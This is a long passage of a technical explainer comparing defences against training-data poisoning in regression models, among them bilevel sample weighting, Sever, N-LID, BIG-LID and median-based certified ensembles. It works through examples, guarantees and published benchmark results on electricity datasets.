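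The approximation is rough. With 200 cosines, the estimated similarity between two samples is typically off by 0.05 to 0.07, where identical samples have a similarity of 1. Predictions that use the approximation can still be accurate. On a regression dataset of 6,500 samples, Rahimi and Recht fitted ridge regression to cosines in 300 random directions and got an error of 3.6% in 20 seconds, compared with 11% in 31 seconds for an exact support vector method. On 18,000 census records, 500 directions gave an error of 5% in 36 seconds, compared with 9% in 13 minutes for the exact method.

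The limit of 200 features helps in finding poison. Unlike a full kernel model with a small λ, a model with 200 coefficients can't pass through 8,000 labels, so it leaves residuals to compare. But it may also miss real local detail. Rahimi and Recht found that random cosines work best when the task is to interpolate smoothly. On a task that required memorising local patterns, random cosines misclassified 11.6% of the test cases, while an exact method misclassified 2.2%. In a regression dataset with such local patterns, some clean samples would have large residuals and could look like poison.

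### The whole procedure and its settings

The complete method has five steps:

1. Scale the features and labels to run from 0 to 1, and calculate the 200 random features for each sample.
2. Set every v to 0, so that every weight is 0.5.
3. Fit the weighted model, calculate the gradient of H, and move each v by 0.01 times its gradient. Repeat this 3,500 times.
4. Round each weight to 0 or 1. Samples with a 1 are kept, and the others are flagged.
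5. Fit one model to the kept samples and another to the flagged ones, and return both.

The regularisation strength λ is 0.01. This is a weak penalty when added to a sum over thousands of squared residuals, so most of the smoothing probably comes from the limit of 200 features. The list of settings does not include γ, which determines how far apart two samples can be and still count as similar, so anyone repeating the work has to choose it.

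These settings come from the eight-page open preprint. Lin and colleagues published the final version in the *IEEE Internet of Things Journal* in 2025, with "Two-Level" replacing "Bilevel" in the title. That version is fourteen pages long, so it may include further tests or different settings.

The step size needs checking because H is an average, so each sample's share of the gradient shrinks as the dataset grows. With 8,000 samples, a sample whose squared residual is 1 above the average has a starting gradient of about −0.125/4,000, or −0.00003. After 3,500 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, its v would be about −0.001 and its weight 0.4999. Rounding would still flag the sample, but the model would hardly have changed since the start. The procedure would then amount to fitting one model to all the data and flagging every sample with an above-average squared residual.

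On clean data with normally distributed errors, that simple rule would flag about 32% of the samples. Lin and colleagues report far fewer false alarms, such as 253 among 8,000 clean samples, so their program probably moved the weights much further than the printed procedure would. It may have used an optimiser that rescales small gradients, as many standard ones do. (The preprint also leaves the factor T out of the derivative of the sigmoid, but with T = 0.5 this only doubles the step.)

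A defender can guard against this problem by looking at the weights before rounding them. If most are close to 0 or 1, the search has separated the samples. If they are all close to 0.5, the search needs more steps or larger ones. Samples that stay near 0.5 after a long search are worth inspecting by hand, because rounding treats a weight of 0.51 the same as one of 0.99.

### Mild poison lowers the average

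Suppose the two poisoned labels in the eight-label example are 2 and 1 instead of being equally wrong. The true division has a constant of 0 and squared errors of 4 and 1 on the flagged samples, so it scores 2.5. If the defender flags only the 2, the 1 stays in the kept part and raises the constant to 1/7. The score is then (2 − 1/7)² ≈ 3.45, so leaving a poisoned sample in the data gives a higher score than the true division.

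The method can miss a mildly poisoned sample because of the same averaging that discourages false alarms. Flagging the sample lowers the average error of the flagged part, just as flagging a clean one would. The only reason to flag it is that keeping it shifts the model. If the other poisoned label is 2, flagging both gives the higher score only when the milder label is above about 1.53.

Gradient ascent makes the same mistake from the first step. The starting constant is 0.375, so the label of 1 has a squared residual of 0.39, below the average of 0.48. Its weight therefore begins to rise along with those of the zeros.

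The effect gets stronger as the poison ratio falls, because a few poisoned samples among many clean ones barely shift the model. The table compares two datasets of 10,000 samples. All the clean labels are 0, half of the poisoned labels are 2, and the other half are 1.9.

| Poisoned samples | Score if all are flagged | Score if only the 2s are flagged | Constant if only the 2s are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
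| 2,000 | 3.81 | 3.20 | 0.211 |
| 100 | 3.81 | 3.96 | 0.010 |

With 2,000 poisoned samples, the true division scores higher than one that leaves half of them in the data. With 100, the true division scores lower, even though a label of 1.9 is almost as wrong as a label of 2. Leaving half of the 100 in the data makes the fitted constant 0.010 instead of 0, which gives a test MSE of only 0.0001.

This matters little if the defender wants an accurate model, because leaving poison in improves the score only where the poison has little effect on the fit. But a utility that wants a list of its compromised meters would miss half of them. Averaging should also make many samples corrupted by random noise hard to catch. Consistent with this, Lin and colleagues found nearly all the additive poison in their tests but much less of the noise.

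One possible remedy is to run the method again on the kept samples. In the example with labels of 2 and 1, the second run starts with six zeros and a 1, and flags the 1. It is hard to decide when to stop, though, because the method's output doesn't show when no poisoned samples are left.

### Adding up the errors instead

*META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) had already applied the same idea to classifiers, by searching for the division in which a model trained on one part has the highest loss on the other. The method adds up the losses on the flagged samples instead of averaging them, and requires the kept part to hold at least a minimum share of the data. That minimum is half if the defender assumes only that most samples are clean.

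Adding up the errors solves the problem with mild poison in the small example. With poisoned labels of 2 and 1, flagging both gives a total of 5, while flagging only the 2 gives 3.45. The method still needs a minimum size for the part the defender keeps. With both poisoned labels at 2, the true division has a total of 8, but the reversed one has 24 because it flags the six clean samples instead of the two poisoned ones. Requiring the defender to keep at least four of the eight samples rules out the reversed division.

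A minimum size would help the averaged score too. When the poisoned labels are 2 and 1, the highest average is 3.57, which comes from the division that keeps only the sample labelled 2 and flags the other seven. Lin and colleagues' formula allows fitting a model to a single sample. Their even starting weights make such a result unlikely, but a defender who tries other starting weights should set a minimum.

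The total has a weakness too: false alarms don't lower it. Flagging both 2s gives 8, and flagging two of the zeros as well still gives 8. This doesn't matter much for Zeng and colleagues, who want a small set of only clean samples for use in other defences and can tolerate losing many clean ones. But losing them could harm a regression model trained on the remaining data.

### When nothing is flagged

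The averaged score is undefined for a division that flags no samples, because the formula then divides a total error of 0 by a sample count of 0. The method therefore can't compare this division with the alternatives, even though it is the correct one for a training set without poison.

The sigmoid never quite reaches 1, so the denominator never quite reaches 0 and a program using the formula doesn't crash. As the weights approach 1, the score remains a weighted average of squared residuals, however small the weights in that average become, so it doesn't fall towards 0. If seven clean labels are 0 and the eighth is 0.2, flagging the eighth scores 0.04, and no other division scores higher. Natural variation is enough to give some division of clean data a positive score, so the method will usually flag something.

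Lin and colleagues suggest that this may explain the method's false alarms on unpoisoned data, where it tends to remove the clean samples that the model fits worst. A high score does not prove that the data are poisoned. Among 8,000 clean samples with normally distributed errors, the largest squared error is typically about 15 times the average, so flagging that sample alone would make the two parts look very different.

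## Dividing by gradients, by neighbourhoods, or into separate groups

Ranking samples by residual can miss poisoned samples with high leverage, because they shrink their own residuals. Sever, N-LID and BIG-LID use other measures, such as how strongly each sample influences the model or how it compares with its neighbours. Another defence trains many models on separate groups of samples and takes the median of their predictions.

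### Sever: samples that pull in the same direction

The gradient of a sample's error describes how that error would change if each weight of the model changed slightly. For a linear model without a constant, the gradient of half the squared error is

g = (w·x − y) x

A sample's gradient is its residual with the sign reversed, multiplied by each feature in turn. It measures how hard the sample pulls on each weight. In a least-squares fit, the gradients of all the samples sum to zero. A poisoned sample with a small residual can still have a large gradient if its features are large.

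Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, reasoned that poison can only shift a model substantially if its gradients are large and point in a consistent direction. Their method looks for that direction:

1. Fit the model to all the samples.
2. Calculate every sample's gradient and subtract the average gradient.
3. Find the direction in which the gradients vary most.
4. Score each sample by its squared distance along that direction.
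5. Remove the samples with the highest scores, and repeat with the rest.

In an example with two features, the true relation is y = x₁ + x₂. The training data contains thirteen clean samples, four of them very noisy, and one poisoned sample. The least-squares fit gives the first feature its correct weight of 1, but the poison lowers the second weight from 1 to 0.5.

| Samples | Features | Label | Residual | Gradient | Score |
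|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 clean | (1, 0) | 3 | 2 | (−2, 0) | 0 |
| 2 clean | (1, 0) | −1 | −2 | (2, 0) | 0 |
| 9 clean | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | (0, −0.5) | 0.25 |
| 1 poisoned | (0, 3) | 0 | −1.5 | (0, 4.5) | 20.25 |

The poisoned sample has a smaller residual than the four noisy ones. But the squared gradients add up to 22.5 along the second feature and 16 along the first, so Sever scores the samples along the second feature, where the poisoned sample has by far the highest score. Without that sample, both weights are 1.

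TRIM gets this case wrong even if the defender correctly sets it to discard one sample. Discarding the poisoned sample leaves a total squared error of 16, while discarding one of the noisy clean samples leaves 15.2. The optimal solution to TRIM's minimisation problem therefore keeps the poisoned sample.

Sever should stop once the poison is gone. At that point, the gradients vary only along the first feature, and another round would start removing the noisy clean samples. The theoretical version stops when the scores add up to less than a threshold, which depends on how much clean gradients vary. In their experiments, Diakonikolas and colleagues used a simpler version that removes a fixed share of the samples in each of a fixed number of rounds. In the regression tests, they ran four rounds, each removing half as many samples as the attacker had added. The defender therefore has to know or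 guess the poison ratio, as with TRIM, and discards about twice as many samples as are poisoned.

### Why the direction matters

In the example, ranking samples by the length of their gradients would also have found the poison. This gets harder as the number of features grows. Suppose a model has 400 weights and each component of a clean gradient is typically about 1 in size. Clean gradients are then about 20 long, and their lengths vary by about 0.7. If the poisoned gradients are similar but have an extra 5 in one shared direction, they are about 20.6 long, which is within the normal variation. But along the shared direction, they lie five times as far out as a typical clean gradient. If a tenth of the samples are poisoned, the variance in that direction is more than three times that in any other, so Sever can find the direction.

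Diakonikolas and colleagues tested this with an attack designed to evade residuals. All the poisoned samples have nearly the same features and the same label, −β. The attacker chooses them to cancel the relation between features and labels in the clean data, so that ridge regression sets every weight to 0 and the model predicts 0 for every sample. The poisoned samples then have residuals of only −β. The attacker can make β small, but must then enlarge the features in proportion to keep the cancellation exact. The gradient is the product of the residual and the features, so it doesn't shrink. A permitted range for the features limits how small the attacker can make β.

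Sever can also miss poisoned samples at first, because a sample that the model fits perfectly has a gradient of zero, whatever its features. In tests on a spam filter with 3% poison, two rounds of Sever gave poor results against 6 of 48 attacks, because the first model classified some of the poisoned emails correctly. Removing other poisoned emails changed the model and made these detectable. The error on the six attacks reached 13.5% with two rounds, but was at most 7.4% with three. The same problem arises with a regression model flexible enough to fit poisoned labels exactly.

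### What Sever guarantees

The guarantee covers an attacker who sees all the data and replaces a share ε of the samples. It requires that the remaining samples meet two conditions for every setting of the model's weights. Their gradients must have a variance of at most σ² in any direction, and their average gradient must lie within σ√ε of the average over the whole population. Then, with a probability of at least 90%, Sever returns a model whose population gradient is no larger than

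γ + O(σ√ε)

Here γ allows for imprecision in the underlying training method, and O(·) hides a constant factor. A small gradient means the model is close to a minimum of the error on clean data, at least for models such as ridge regression that have only one minimum. The bound doesn't depend on the number of features d, whereas the share of poison that simple outlier removal tolerates shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

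For linear regression, the guarantee becomes a bound on the error in the weights, also of order √ε. It assumes that the true relation is linear, with noise that has limited variance and doesn't depend on the features. The features must also vary enough in every direction without too many extreme values. The proof requires on the order of d⁵/ε² samples, which for 10 features and 10% poison is 10 million times an unspecified constant.

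Few real datasets come close to this. Diakonikolas and colleagues' drug-discovery data had 410 features and 3,084 training samples, and Sever still had the lowest error of the methods they compared. The theorem explains why the method should scale to many features, but a defender can't use it to certify a particular cleaned dataset. Because the bound is proportional to √ε, the poison must fall to a quarter of its original amount to halve the bound.

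### Measuring dimension from distances

A defender can also look for poison without using the model. If an attacker moves samples away from the clean data, the distances from those samples to their neighbours may be unusual. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) summarises these distances in one number.

The idea comes from how quickly a growing ball fills with samples. If samples are spread evenly along a line, doubling the radius of a ball around one of them doubles the number inside. On a flat surface, it quadruples the number. The dimension is therefore the exponent m for which the count grows as rᵐ. If F(r) is the probability that another sample lies within distance r, the LID at that distance is

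LID(r) = r F′(r) / F(r)

and the LID of the sample is the limit as r approaches 0. In practice, an analyst estimates it from the distances r₁ to rₖ to the k nearest neighbours:

LID ≈ −1 / [ (1/k) Σ ln(rᵢ / r_max) ]

where r_max is the largest of these distances. If a sample has four neighbours at distances of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, its estimated LID is 1.7. An isolated sample might have neighbours at 0.85, 0.9, 0.95 and 1, which gives 12.5. From far away, all the neighbours seem about equally distant, and the formula turns this into a high dimension.

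### N-LID

Weerasinghe, Erfani and colleagues (2020), in *Defending Regression Learners Against Poisoning Attacks*, compare each sample with its surroundings. Their measure, N-LID, is the average LID of a sample's k nearest neighbours divided by the sample's own LID. They rescale it to run from 0 to 1 and convert the result, v, into a weight for training:

weight = 1 − √(2v − v²)

The sample with the lowest N-LID gets a weight of 1 and the one with the highest gets 0. The weights fall quickly in between, to 0.56 at v = 0.1 and 0.13 at v = 0.5, so many clean samples lose influence too. Weerasinghe and colleagues also tried gentler curves, but this one worked best on most of their data. The method doesn't divide the data or need a poison ratio, and it works with any model that accepts weighted samples.

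The formula treats high N-LID as suspicious, but the isolated sample above would get a high weight if its neighbours are ordinary, because its N-LID would be 1.7/12.5, or about 0.14. Weerasinghe and colleagues nevertheless report higher values for poisoned samples, including one of 2.89, than for clean ones. Either their program inverts the printed ratio, or their poison had a lower LID than its surroundings. The second could happen if poisoned samples cluster together, because a few very close neighbours lower the LID. Anyone using N-LID should check on a simulated attack whether the poison has high or low values.

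N-LID can't detect additive or noise poison if it measures distances using features alone, because that poison changes only labels. Including the label adds only one coordinate, which has little effect on distances between samples with hundreds of features. If an attack copies a training sample's features exactly, as Flip does, the distance between the copy and the original can be 0, and the logarithm in N-LID is then undefined.

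### Where the 76% comes from

Weerasinghe and colleagues tested N-LID against the optimised attack of Jagielski and colleagues, at poison ratios up to 0.2. The five datasets covered house prices, loans, the stability of a simulated electricity grid, the performance of computer hardware, and a simulated network of radio listeners that rate how likely each transmitter is to be hostile. The table gives the change in average MSE compared with undefended ridge regression. The first figure in each pair is for poison that started from boundary flips, and the second is for poison that started from inverse flips.

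| Data | Features | Training samples | N-LID | TRIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 274 | 840 | −67%, −68% | −38%, −70% |
| Loans | 88 | 840 | −12%, −9% | −2%, −1% |
| Radio | 111 | 502 | 0%, −4% | +32%, +7% |
| Grid | 12 | 840 | −3%, 0% | −7%, −1% |
| Hardware | 6 | 125 | −76%, −77% | −86%, −62% |

The paper's headline claim of up to 76% lower MSE comes from the hardware data, the smallest of the five datasets. TRIM did better there against one of the two attacks. The results on house prices and loans are better evidence for N-LID, because it beat or nearly matched TRIM without knowing how many samples were poisoned. On the radio data, the paper's case study, N-LID made almost no difference. A version that knows in advance how the values are distributed among clean and poisoned samples cut the error there by 21% and 29%, but a real defender would have to guess those distributions.

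Weerasinghe and colleagues suggest that N-LID works less well with few features because LID can then take only a narrow range of values, so clean and poisoned samples overlap. The hardware data has only six features but doesn't fit this pattern.

One of the paper's figures must be wrong. It reports that boundary flips raised the undefended model's error on house prices by 25.6%. If N-LID then cut that error by 67%, the result would be less than half the undefended model's error on clean data. But without poison, all the defences performed about as well as ordinary ridge regression. The figures would be consistent if the error had risen 25.6-fold.

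Weerasinghe and colleagues also found that, in the original tests of TRIM, the code of Jagielski and colleagues placed the poisoned samples after the clean ones, and that TRIM's first fit used the first n rows. Those rows were exactly the clean samples, so TRIM started with the correct selection instead of a random one. When Weerasinghe and colleagues shuffled the rows before running TRIM, its results were much worse. The near-perfect recovery in the 2018 study is therefore weak evidence of how TRIM performs from a random start.

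### BIG-LID for curved relations

The same group extended the approach to nonlinear regression. Weerasinghe, Abraham and colleagues (2021), in *Closing the BIG-LID*, found that when few samples are poisoned, their LID values get lost among those of the clean samples. BIG-LID therefore narrows down the candidates first:

1. Train the model, and calculate how much a small change to each training sample would alter the error on a validation set.
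2. Select the samples with the most influence, which should include a larger share of poison than the whole dataset.
3. Fit two overlapping bell curves to the logarithms of these samples' LIDs, and add the samples that probably belong to the poisoned group to a list of suspects.
4. Give all suspects a low weight, retrain the model, and repeat.

At the end, the defender keeps the model with the lowest validation error from any round. This choice has the same weakness as cross-validation if the validation set contains poison.

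BIG-LID, unlike N-LID as printed, treats a high LID as suspicious. By the eightieth round, it was flagging more than half of the poisoned samples on all three test datasets, along with a smaller share of the clean ones. False alarms can still outnumber correct flags. For example, if 100 of 1,000 samples are poisoned, flagging half of the poisoned samples and 6% of the clean ones gives 50 correct flags and 54 false alarms. Removing the flagged samples made predictions worse, so the method only lowers their weights.

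The attack in these tests kept each poisoned sample within a fixed distance of a genuine one. At 10% poison, it raised the MSE of undefended ridge regression by 7.4% on household appliance data, 24.4% on house prices and 28.8% on heart disease. With BIG-LID, the rise stayed below 5% on the appliance and house-price data up to 6% poison. That is a useful improvement for house prices, but the appliance result is weak evidence for the defence because the attack did little damage there anyway. TRIM, RANSAC and Huber regression did worse than no defence in most of the tests. Weerasinghe and colleagues say TRIM failed because it discards clean samples, which matter more when the relation is curved and each region has few samples.

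They also tested an attacker who knows about BIG-LID and tries to keep the LID of the poison low. This attack raised the error by less than 1% with 10% poison. But it relied on gradients, which are misleading here because a sample's nearest neighbours change as it moves. A search that doesn't use gradients might do better, so the test doesn't rule out an effective adaptive attack.

### Separate groups and a vote

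Every method so far relies on assessing individual samples. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) avoids this for classifiers by dividing the training set into many groups that share no samples. It trains one model on each group, and the models vote on every prediction. A poisoned sample can corrupt only the model trained on its group. If one category leads by enough votes, a few corrupted models can't change the result, however the attacker designed the poison.

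A prediction's certificate is the number of changes to the training data that it provably withstands. Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted training images on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but against only nine on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

A fixed rule has to assign each sample to a group independently of the other samples, for example by a calculation on its contents. Otherwise, inserting one sample could shift others into different groups. If the rule uses the label, an attacker who changes a sample's label can move it to another group and so affect two models. A rule that uses only the features avoids this when the attacker can change only labels.

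### The median of nine predictions

Regression models can't vote in the same way, because their predictions are rarely identical. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, use the median instead. They choose an upper limit and treat each prediction as a vote for "at or below the limit" or "above it". The median stays at or below the limit as long as most of the predictions do. With an odd number of groups T, it stays there if the number of corrupted groups is no more than

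R = (number of predictions at or below the limit) − (T + 1)/2

The calculation for a lower limit is the same in reverse, and the certificate for a range is the smaller of the two.

Suppose nine models predict 4.7, 4.8, 4.9, 5.0, 5.0, 5.1, 5.2, 5.3 and 5.4 for a new case. The median is 5.0. All nine predictions are within the range 4.5 to 5.5, so the certificate R is 9 − 5 = 4. For the range 4.85 to 5.15, six predictions are at or below the upper limit and seven are at or above the lower one. Subtracting 5 from each count gives 1 and 2, and R is the smaller of these, 1. The table shows how far an attacker could move the median.

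| Corrupted groups | Lowest possible median | Highest possible median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| 5 | No limit | No limit |

The attacker moves the median furthest by replacing predictions at one end with extreme values at the other. If they replace the four lowest of the nine predictions with enormous values, the five untouched predictions run from 5.0 to 5.4, and the median is the highest of these, 5.4. An attacker who corrupts a fifth group has a majority and can set the median to any value. If the predictions were averaged instead, corrupting one group would be enough to do this.

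The table also applies if the data are already poisoned. If at most four of the nine groups contain poison, the median from clean data would also lie between 4.7 and 5.4, and the defender doesn't have to know which groups are poisoned. But the certificate only bounds how far poison can move the prediction, which may be far from the truth even with clean data.

### The cost of small groups

The certificate assumes that a single poisoned sample can completely change its group's model, so four corrupted groups may contain only four poisoned samples in total. That is 0.05% of a training set of 8,000 samples.

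Withstanding more poison requires more groups. To guarantee any prediction against p poisoned samples, a defender needs at least 2p + 1 groups. If those p samples are a share c of the training set, each group has room for only about 1/(2c) samples, however large the dataset is:

| Poison ratio to withstand | Largest average group size |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 500 |
| 1% | 50 |
| 4% | 12 or 13 |
| 20% | 2 or 3 |

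A model trained on 50 samples can't learn much about house prices from 275 features. Its predictions scatter widely, so fewer of them fall within any useful range, which is another reason the certificates shrink. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) notes that such methods may need thousands of models and thousands of times more data than a single model.

Hammoudeh and Lowd tested their methods on five regression datasets with 2,600 to 308,000 training samples, and on one spam dataset. They counted a prediction as certified only if it provably stayed close to the true label: within 15% for house and diamond prices, 3 °C for temperatures and 3 years for life expectancy. On one set of house prices and on life expectancy, their best ensemble certified half of the test predictions against changes to 1% of the training data (26 of 2,600 samples). Accuracy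 was up to 28% lower for the ensemble with the smallest groups than for a single model trained on all the data.

They also certified a simpler method that uses no groups. It predicts the median label of a case's k nearest training samples, and the calculation is the same as before, with k labels in place of T predictions. It was less accurate but gave larger certificates, because k can be large without shrinking the training set. On the same house prices, it certified 30% of predictions against changes to 4% of the data.

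An ensemble may give no protection beyond what its certificate guarantees. If an additive attack poisons randomly chosen labels, every group receives about the same share of poison, and the median prediction rises about as much as the prediction of a single model trained on all the data. A defence that discards samples with large residuals would find most of this poison if the added amount is large.

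### Tighter certificates

Most models don't change completely because of one sample, so the basic certificate is too pessimistic. Hammoudeh and Lowd also calculate how many changes it takes to push each group's prediction past the limit. If every group in the example withstands one change and fails at the second, the certificate for 4.5 to 5.5 rises from 4 to 9, because corrupting five groups takes ten changes. For 4.85 to 5.15, it rises from 1 to 3.

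For each group, the defender retrains the model once for every sample, leaving that sample out, and checks that the prediction stays within the limit. This takes a lot of computing. The check covers only deletions, but it is still useful against injection, because deleting the injected samples from a poisoned set restores the clean one. Hammoudeh and Lowd got their best ensemble results by combining this method with groups that share some of their data. Each poisoned sample can then affect several models, so finding the exact certificate becomes a hard optimisation problem.

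Later work has concentrated on classifiers. *Run-Off Election* (2023) improves the voting rule, and *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (2023) gives each model a separate group of features instead of samples. This second method also applies to regression, through Hammoudeh and Lowd's median. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that voting over separate groups is within a constant factor of the best possible defence if its conjecture holds and each model learns from as few samples as possible.

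Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, question whether many groups are necessary. They consider attackers who change only category labels, and calculate how many changes each group's model can withstand. One of their models is kernel ridge regression, used here to predict categories. On CIFAR-10 with λ = 100, the median certificate was 219 changed labels with 10 groups and 173 with 1,000. On MNIST with λ = 0.1, it was 356 with 12 groups and 82 with 1,200. With weaker regularisation, more groups helped. On a smaller task, telling the digit 1 from 7, a single model trained on all the data had better certificates than any ensemble of the same models.

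The reason kernel ridge regression is convenient here applies to numerical labels as well. Rearranging its formula gives each prediction as a weighted sum of the training labels:

f(x) = Σ cᵢyᵢ, with c = (K + λI)⁻¹k(x)

where k(x) lists the similarities between the new case and the training samples. The weights cᵢ depend on the features and λ but not on the labels. If labels have to stay between 0 and 1, changing one of them moves the prediction by at most the size of its weight. The m largest weights, ignoring their signs, therefore add up to a limit on the damage from m changed labels. If the largest weights are about 0.002, for example, an attacker who changes 80 of 8,000 labels can move the prediction by at most 0.16. This limit requires no groups, but it doesn't cover altered features or injected samples, or a λ chosen using the poisoned labels.

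*Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) also certifies a single model, by calculating limits on how far poison could shift its weights during training. This method could be combined with dividing the data into separate groups.

Certificates describe the worst case, and actual attacks often do less damage. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tested an ensemble of 20 language models after an attacker had manipulated 10% of the data. In one test, the attack succeeded 35.7% of the time against a single model and 1.5% of the time against the ensemble. Regression may benefit less, because a median moves if all the predictions shift together, whereas a majority vote can discard a rare wrong answer completely.

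## Comparing the methods on the four attacks

Lin and colleagues compared their method with iTRIM, Huber regression and Sever on four datasets from electricity systems. They used additive poison, noise corruption, Flip and the optimised attack of Jagielski and colleagues, at poison ratios from 0.1 to 0.4. Each dataset had between 8,000 and 9,800 clean training samples, with features and labels scaled to run from 0 to 1:

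- Stability is a simulated grid with four nodes. The model predicts how stable it is from 11 features, such as how quickly its participants react.
- DERMS contains the logs of a controller that manages many small energy sources. The model predicts the controller's actions from the measurements it receives.
- Appliances records the electricity use of the appliances in one home, with 28 features such as kitchen humidity and the weather.
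- Power plant records the hourly output of a gas and steam plant, with four features such as the outside temperature.

The table gives a selection of the results. Each pair is precision / recall, in per cent.

| Attack | Data | Poison ratio | New method | iTRIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Stability | 0.1 | 99.9 / 100 | 93.2 / 100 |
| Additive | DERMS | 0.1 | 100 / 100 | 65.5 / 100 |
| Flip | DERMS | 0.1 | 85.5 / 96.7 | 63.3 / 96.6 |
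| Flip | DERMS | 0.4 | 97.8 / 97.8 | 99.6 / 18.5 |
| Flip | Stability | 0.4 | 100 / 100 | 10.0 / 7.4 |
| Optimised | Appliances | 0.1 | 90.9 / 98.8 | 80.3 / 98.7 |
| Optimised | DERMS | 0.3 | 95.3 / 90.6 | 88.2 / 95.4 |
| Noise | Stability | 0.1 | 35.2 / 67.8 | 83.8 / 32.3 |
| Noise | DERMS | 0.1 | 14.1 / 6.4 | 34.3 / 31.3 |
| Noise | DERMS | 0.4 | 45.9 / 5.5 | 73.8 / 25.5 |
| Noise | Appliances | 0.1 | 42.4 / 1.4 | 46.7 / 26.4 |

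Huber regression has no precision or recall because it doesn't flag samples. Sever does flag them, but Lin and colleagues give only its test MSE on poisoned data.

### Where iTRIM loses precision

The new method found practically all the additive poison on every dataset, with almost no false alarms. iTRIM also found all of it, but discarded more clean samples. For Flip at ratios up to 0.3, the recall of the two methods never differed by more than 0.1 percentage points, and iTRIM again discarded more clean samples. On DERMS at a ratio of 0.1, the attacker added 978 Flip samples to 8,800 clean ones. Both methods found about 945 of the Flip samples, but iTRIM discarded about 550 clean samples and the new method about 160.

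On the Stability and power plant datasets, this difference comes from the spacing of iTRIM's guesses, which seem to have been 0.02 apart. A poison ratio of 0.1 means 0.111 poisoned samples for every clean one, so the first guess that removes all the poison is 0.12. It discards 10.7% of the data, giving a precision of 93%. The same calculation gives 96.9%, 98.2% and 98.8% at the higher ratios, which exactly match the results for additive poison on both datasets. iTRIM therefore ranked the samples perfectly, and more closely spaced guesses would have removed almost all of the difference.

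On the other two datasets, iTRIM overestimated the amount of additive poison, by one step on Appliances and three or four on DERMS, because the loss kept falling after the poison had been removed.

The new method and iTRIM were more evenly matched on the optimised attack. On DERMS at a ratio of 0.3, the new method missed about 350 of 3,771 poisoned samples and discarded 170 clean ones, while iTRIM missed about 170 and discarded 480 clean ones.

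### Flip at a ratio of 0.4

The new method has its clearest advantage when the Flip attack poisons 40% of the data. Its precision and recall were at least 97.8% on all four datasets, while iTRIM's recall fell to 7.4% on Stability, 18.5% on DERMS, 84.9% on the power plant data and 89.5% on Appliances.

On Stability, the training set had 8,000 clean samples and 5,333 poisoned ones. iTRIM flagged about 3,950 samples, of which only 395 were poisoned, a precision of 10%. Removing them raised the poison ratio from 40% to 53%. Flagging samples at random would have given a precision of 40%, the same as the poison ratio. iTRIM's much lower precision means that the model was fitting the poison and rejecting the clean data, as TRIM did after a bad start in the example of the line through the origin.

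iTRIM failed differently on DERMS. Almost everything it flagged there was poisoned, but it stopped far too early. Müller and colleagues had tested it only up to 10% poison, so these results don't contradict theirs.

### The printed errors are a hundred times too large

The results on noise are easier to judge if we know how large an ordinary error is. Lin and colleagues report test MSEs of 0.338 to 1.160 for the oracle, but these can't be right for labels between 0 and 1, because always predicting 0.5 would give an MSE of at most 0.25.

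Lin and colleagues must have multiplied their MSEs by 100, although they don't mention it. When half of the labels are too high by 2, as in the additive attack, a model that predicts midway between the clean and poisoned labels is wrong by 1 everywhere, so its MSE is 1. The printed errors of Huber regression in that test were 99.1, 100.8, 102.9 and 103.0.

The oracle's true MSE on Stability is then 0.00449, so its typical error is the square root of this, 0.067. The typical error is 0.058 on the power plant dataset, 0.083 on Appliances and 0.108 on DERMS. An additive shift of 2 is between 19 and 34 times as large as these errors.

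### Noise that looks like ordinary error

On Stability at a ratio of 0.1, noise corrupted 800 of the 8,000 labels. The new method found 542 of them but also discarded 999 clean samples. iTRIM found 258 and discarded 50 clean samples.

These results look very different mainly because the new method flagged five times as many samples. Suppose a defender knew the oracle and simply flagged the samples with the largest errors. If the clean errors follow a normal distribution and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, this defender would do about as well:

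| Samples flagged | Corrupted samples found by | Number found | Number found using the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 308 | iTRIM | 258 | About 280 |
| 1,541 | New method | 542 | About 510 |

Both methods are therefore close to the best a defender can do using errors alone. Much of the noise is too small to stand out. About 26% of the corrupted labels on Stability moved by less than the typical clean error of 0.067, and on DERMS the figure is about 41%. A defender can catch more corrupted samples only by discarding many more clean ones.

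Even allowing for this, the new method did worse than iTRIM on DERMS, with lower precision and lower recall. Its precision was 14.1% at a ratio of 0.1 and 45.9% at a ratio of 0.4, little better than the 10% and 40% expected from random flagging. It flagged about 400 samples at every ratio, including about 4.3% of the clean ones, and it flagged the same percentage when there was no poison. The noise seems to have hardly affected which samples it chose. It probably picked those that the model fits badly because of patterns over time.

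On Appliances, the new method flagged only about 30 of the 9,800 samples, whatever the ratio. iTRIM found about a quarter of the corrupted labels. The new method may have flagged so few because its averaged score favours flagging a few extreme samples.

### Does missing the noise matter?

Lin and colleagues defend these results by arguing that small draws hardly affect the model, and a rough calculation supports this. A least-squares fit of their model's 200 coefficients to 8,000 samples passes about 200/8,000, or 2.5%, of the noise variance on to its predictions. With a tenth of the labels corrupted, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 adds 0.004 to the average variance of a label. The test MSE therefore rises by about 0.0001, which is 2% of the oracle's MSE on Stability. At a ratio of 0.4, the rise is only about 9%.

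Huber regression, which discards no data, had an MSE of 0.0047 on Stability even with half of the labels corrupted, compared with 0.0046 for the oracle. On Appliances, the new method had the lowest test MSE of the four defences under noise at ratios up to 0.4, although it left almost all the noise in the data.

The argument applies to missed samples but not to false alarms, because the 999 clean samples that the new method discarded on Stability had no added noise. The argument also doesn't help a utility that wants a list of its worn sensors, since about six out of seven readings flagged on DERMS at a ratio of 0.1 were genuine.

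### Test MSE and discarded clean samples

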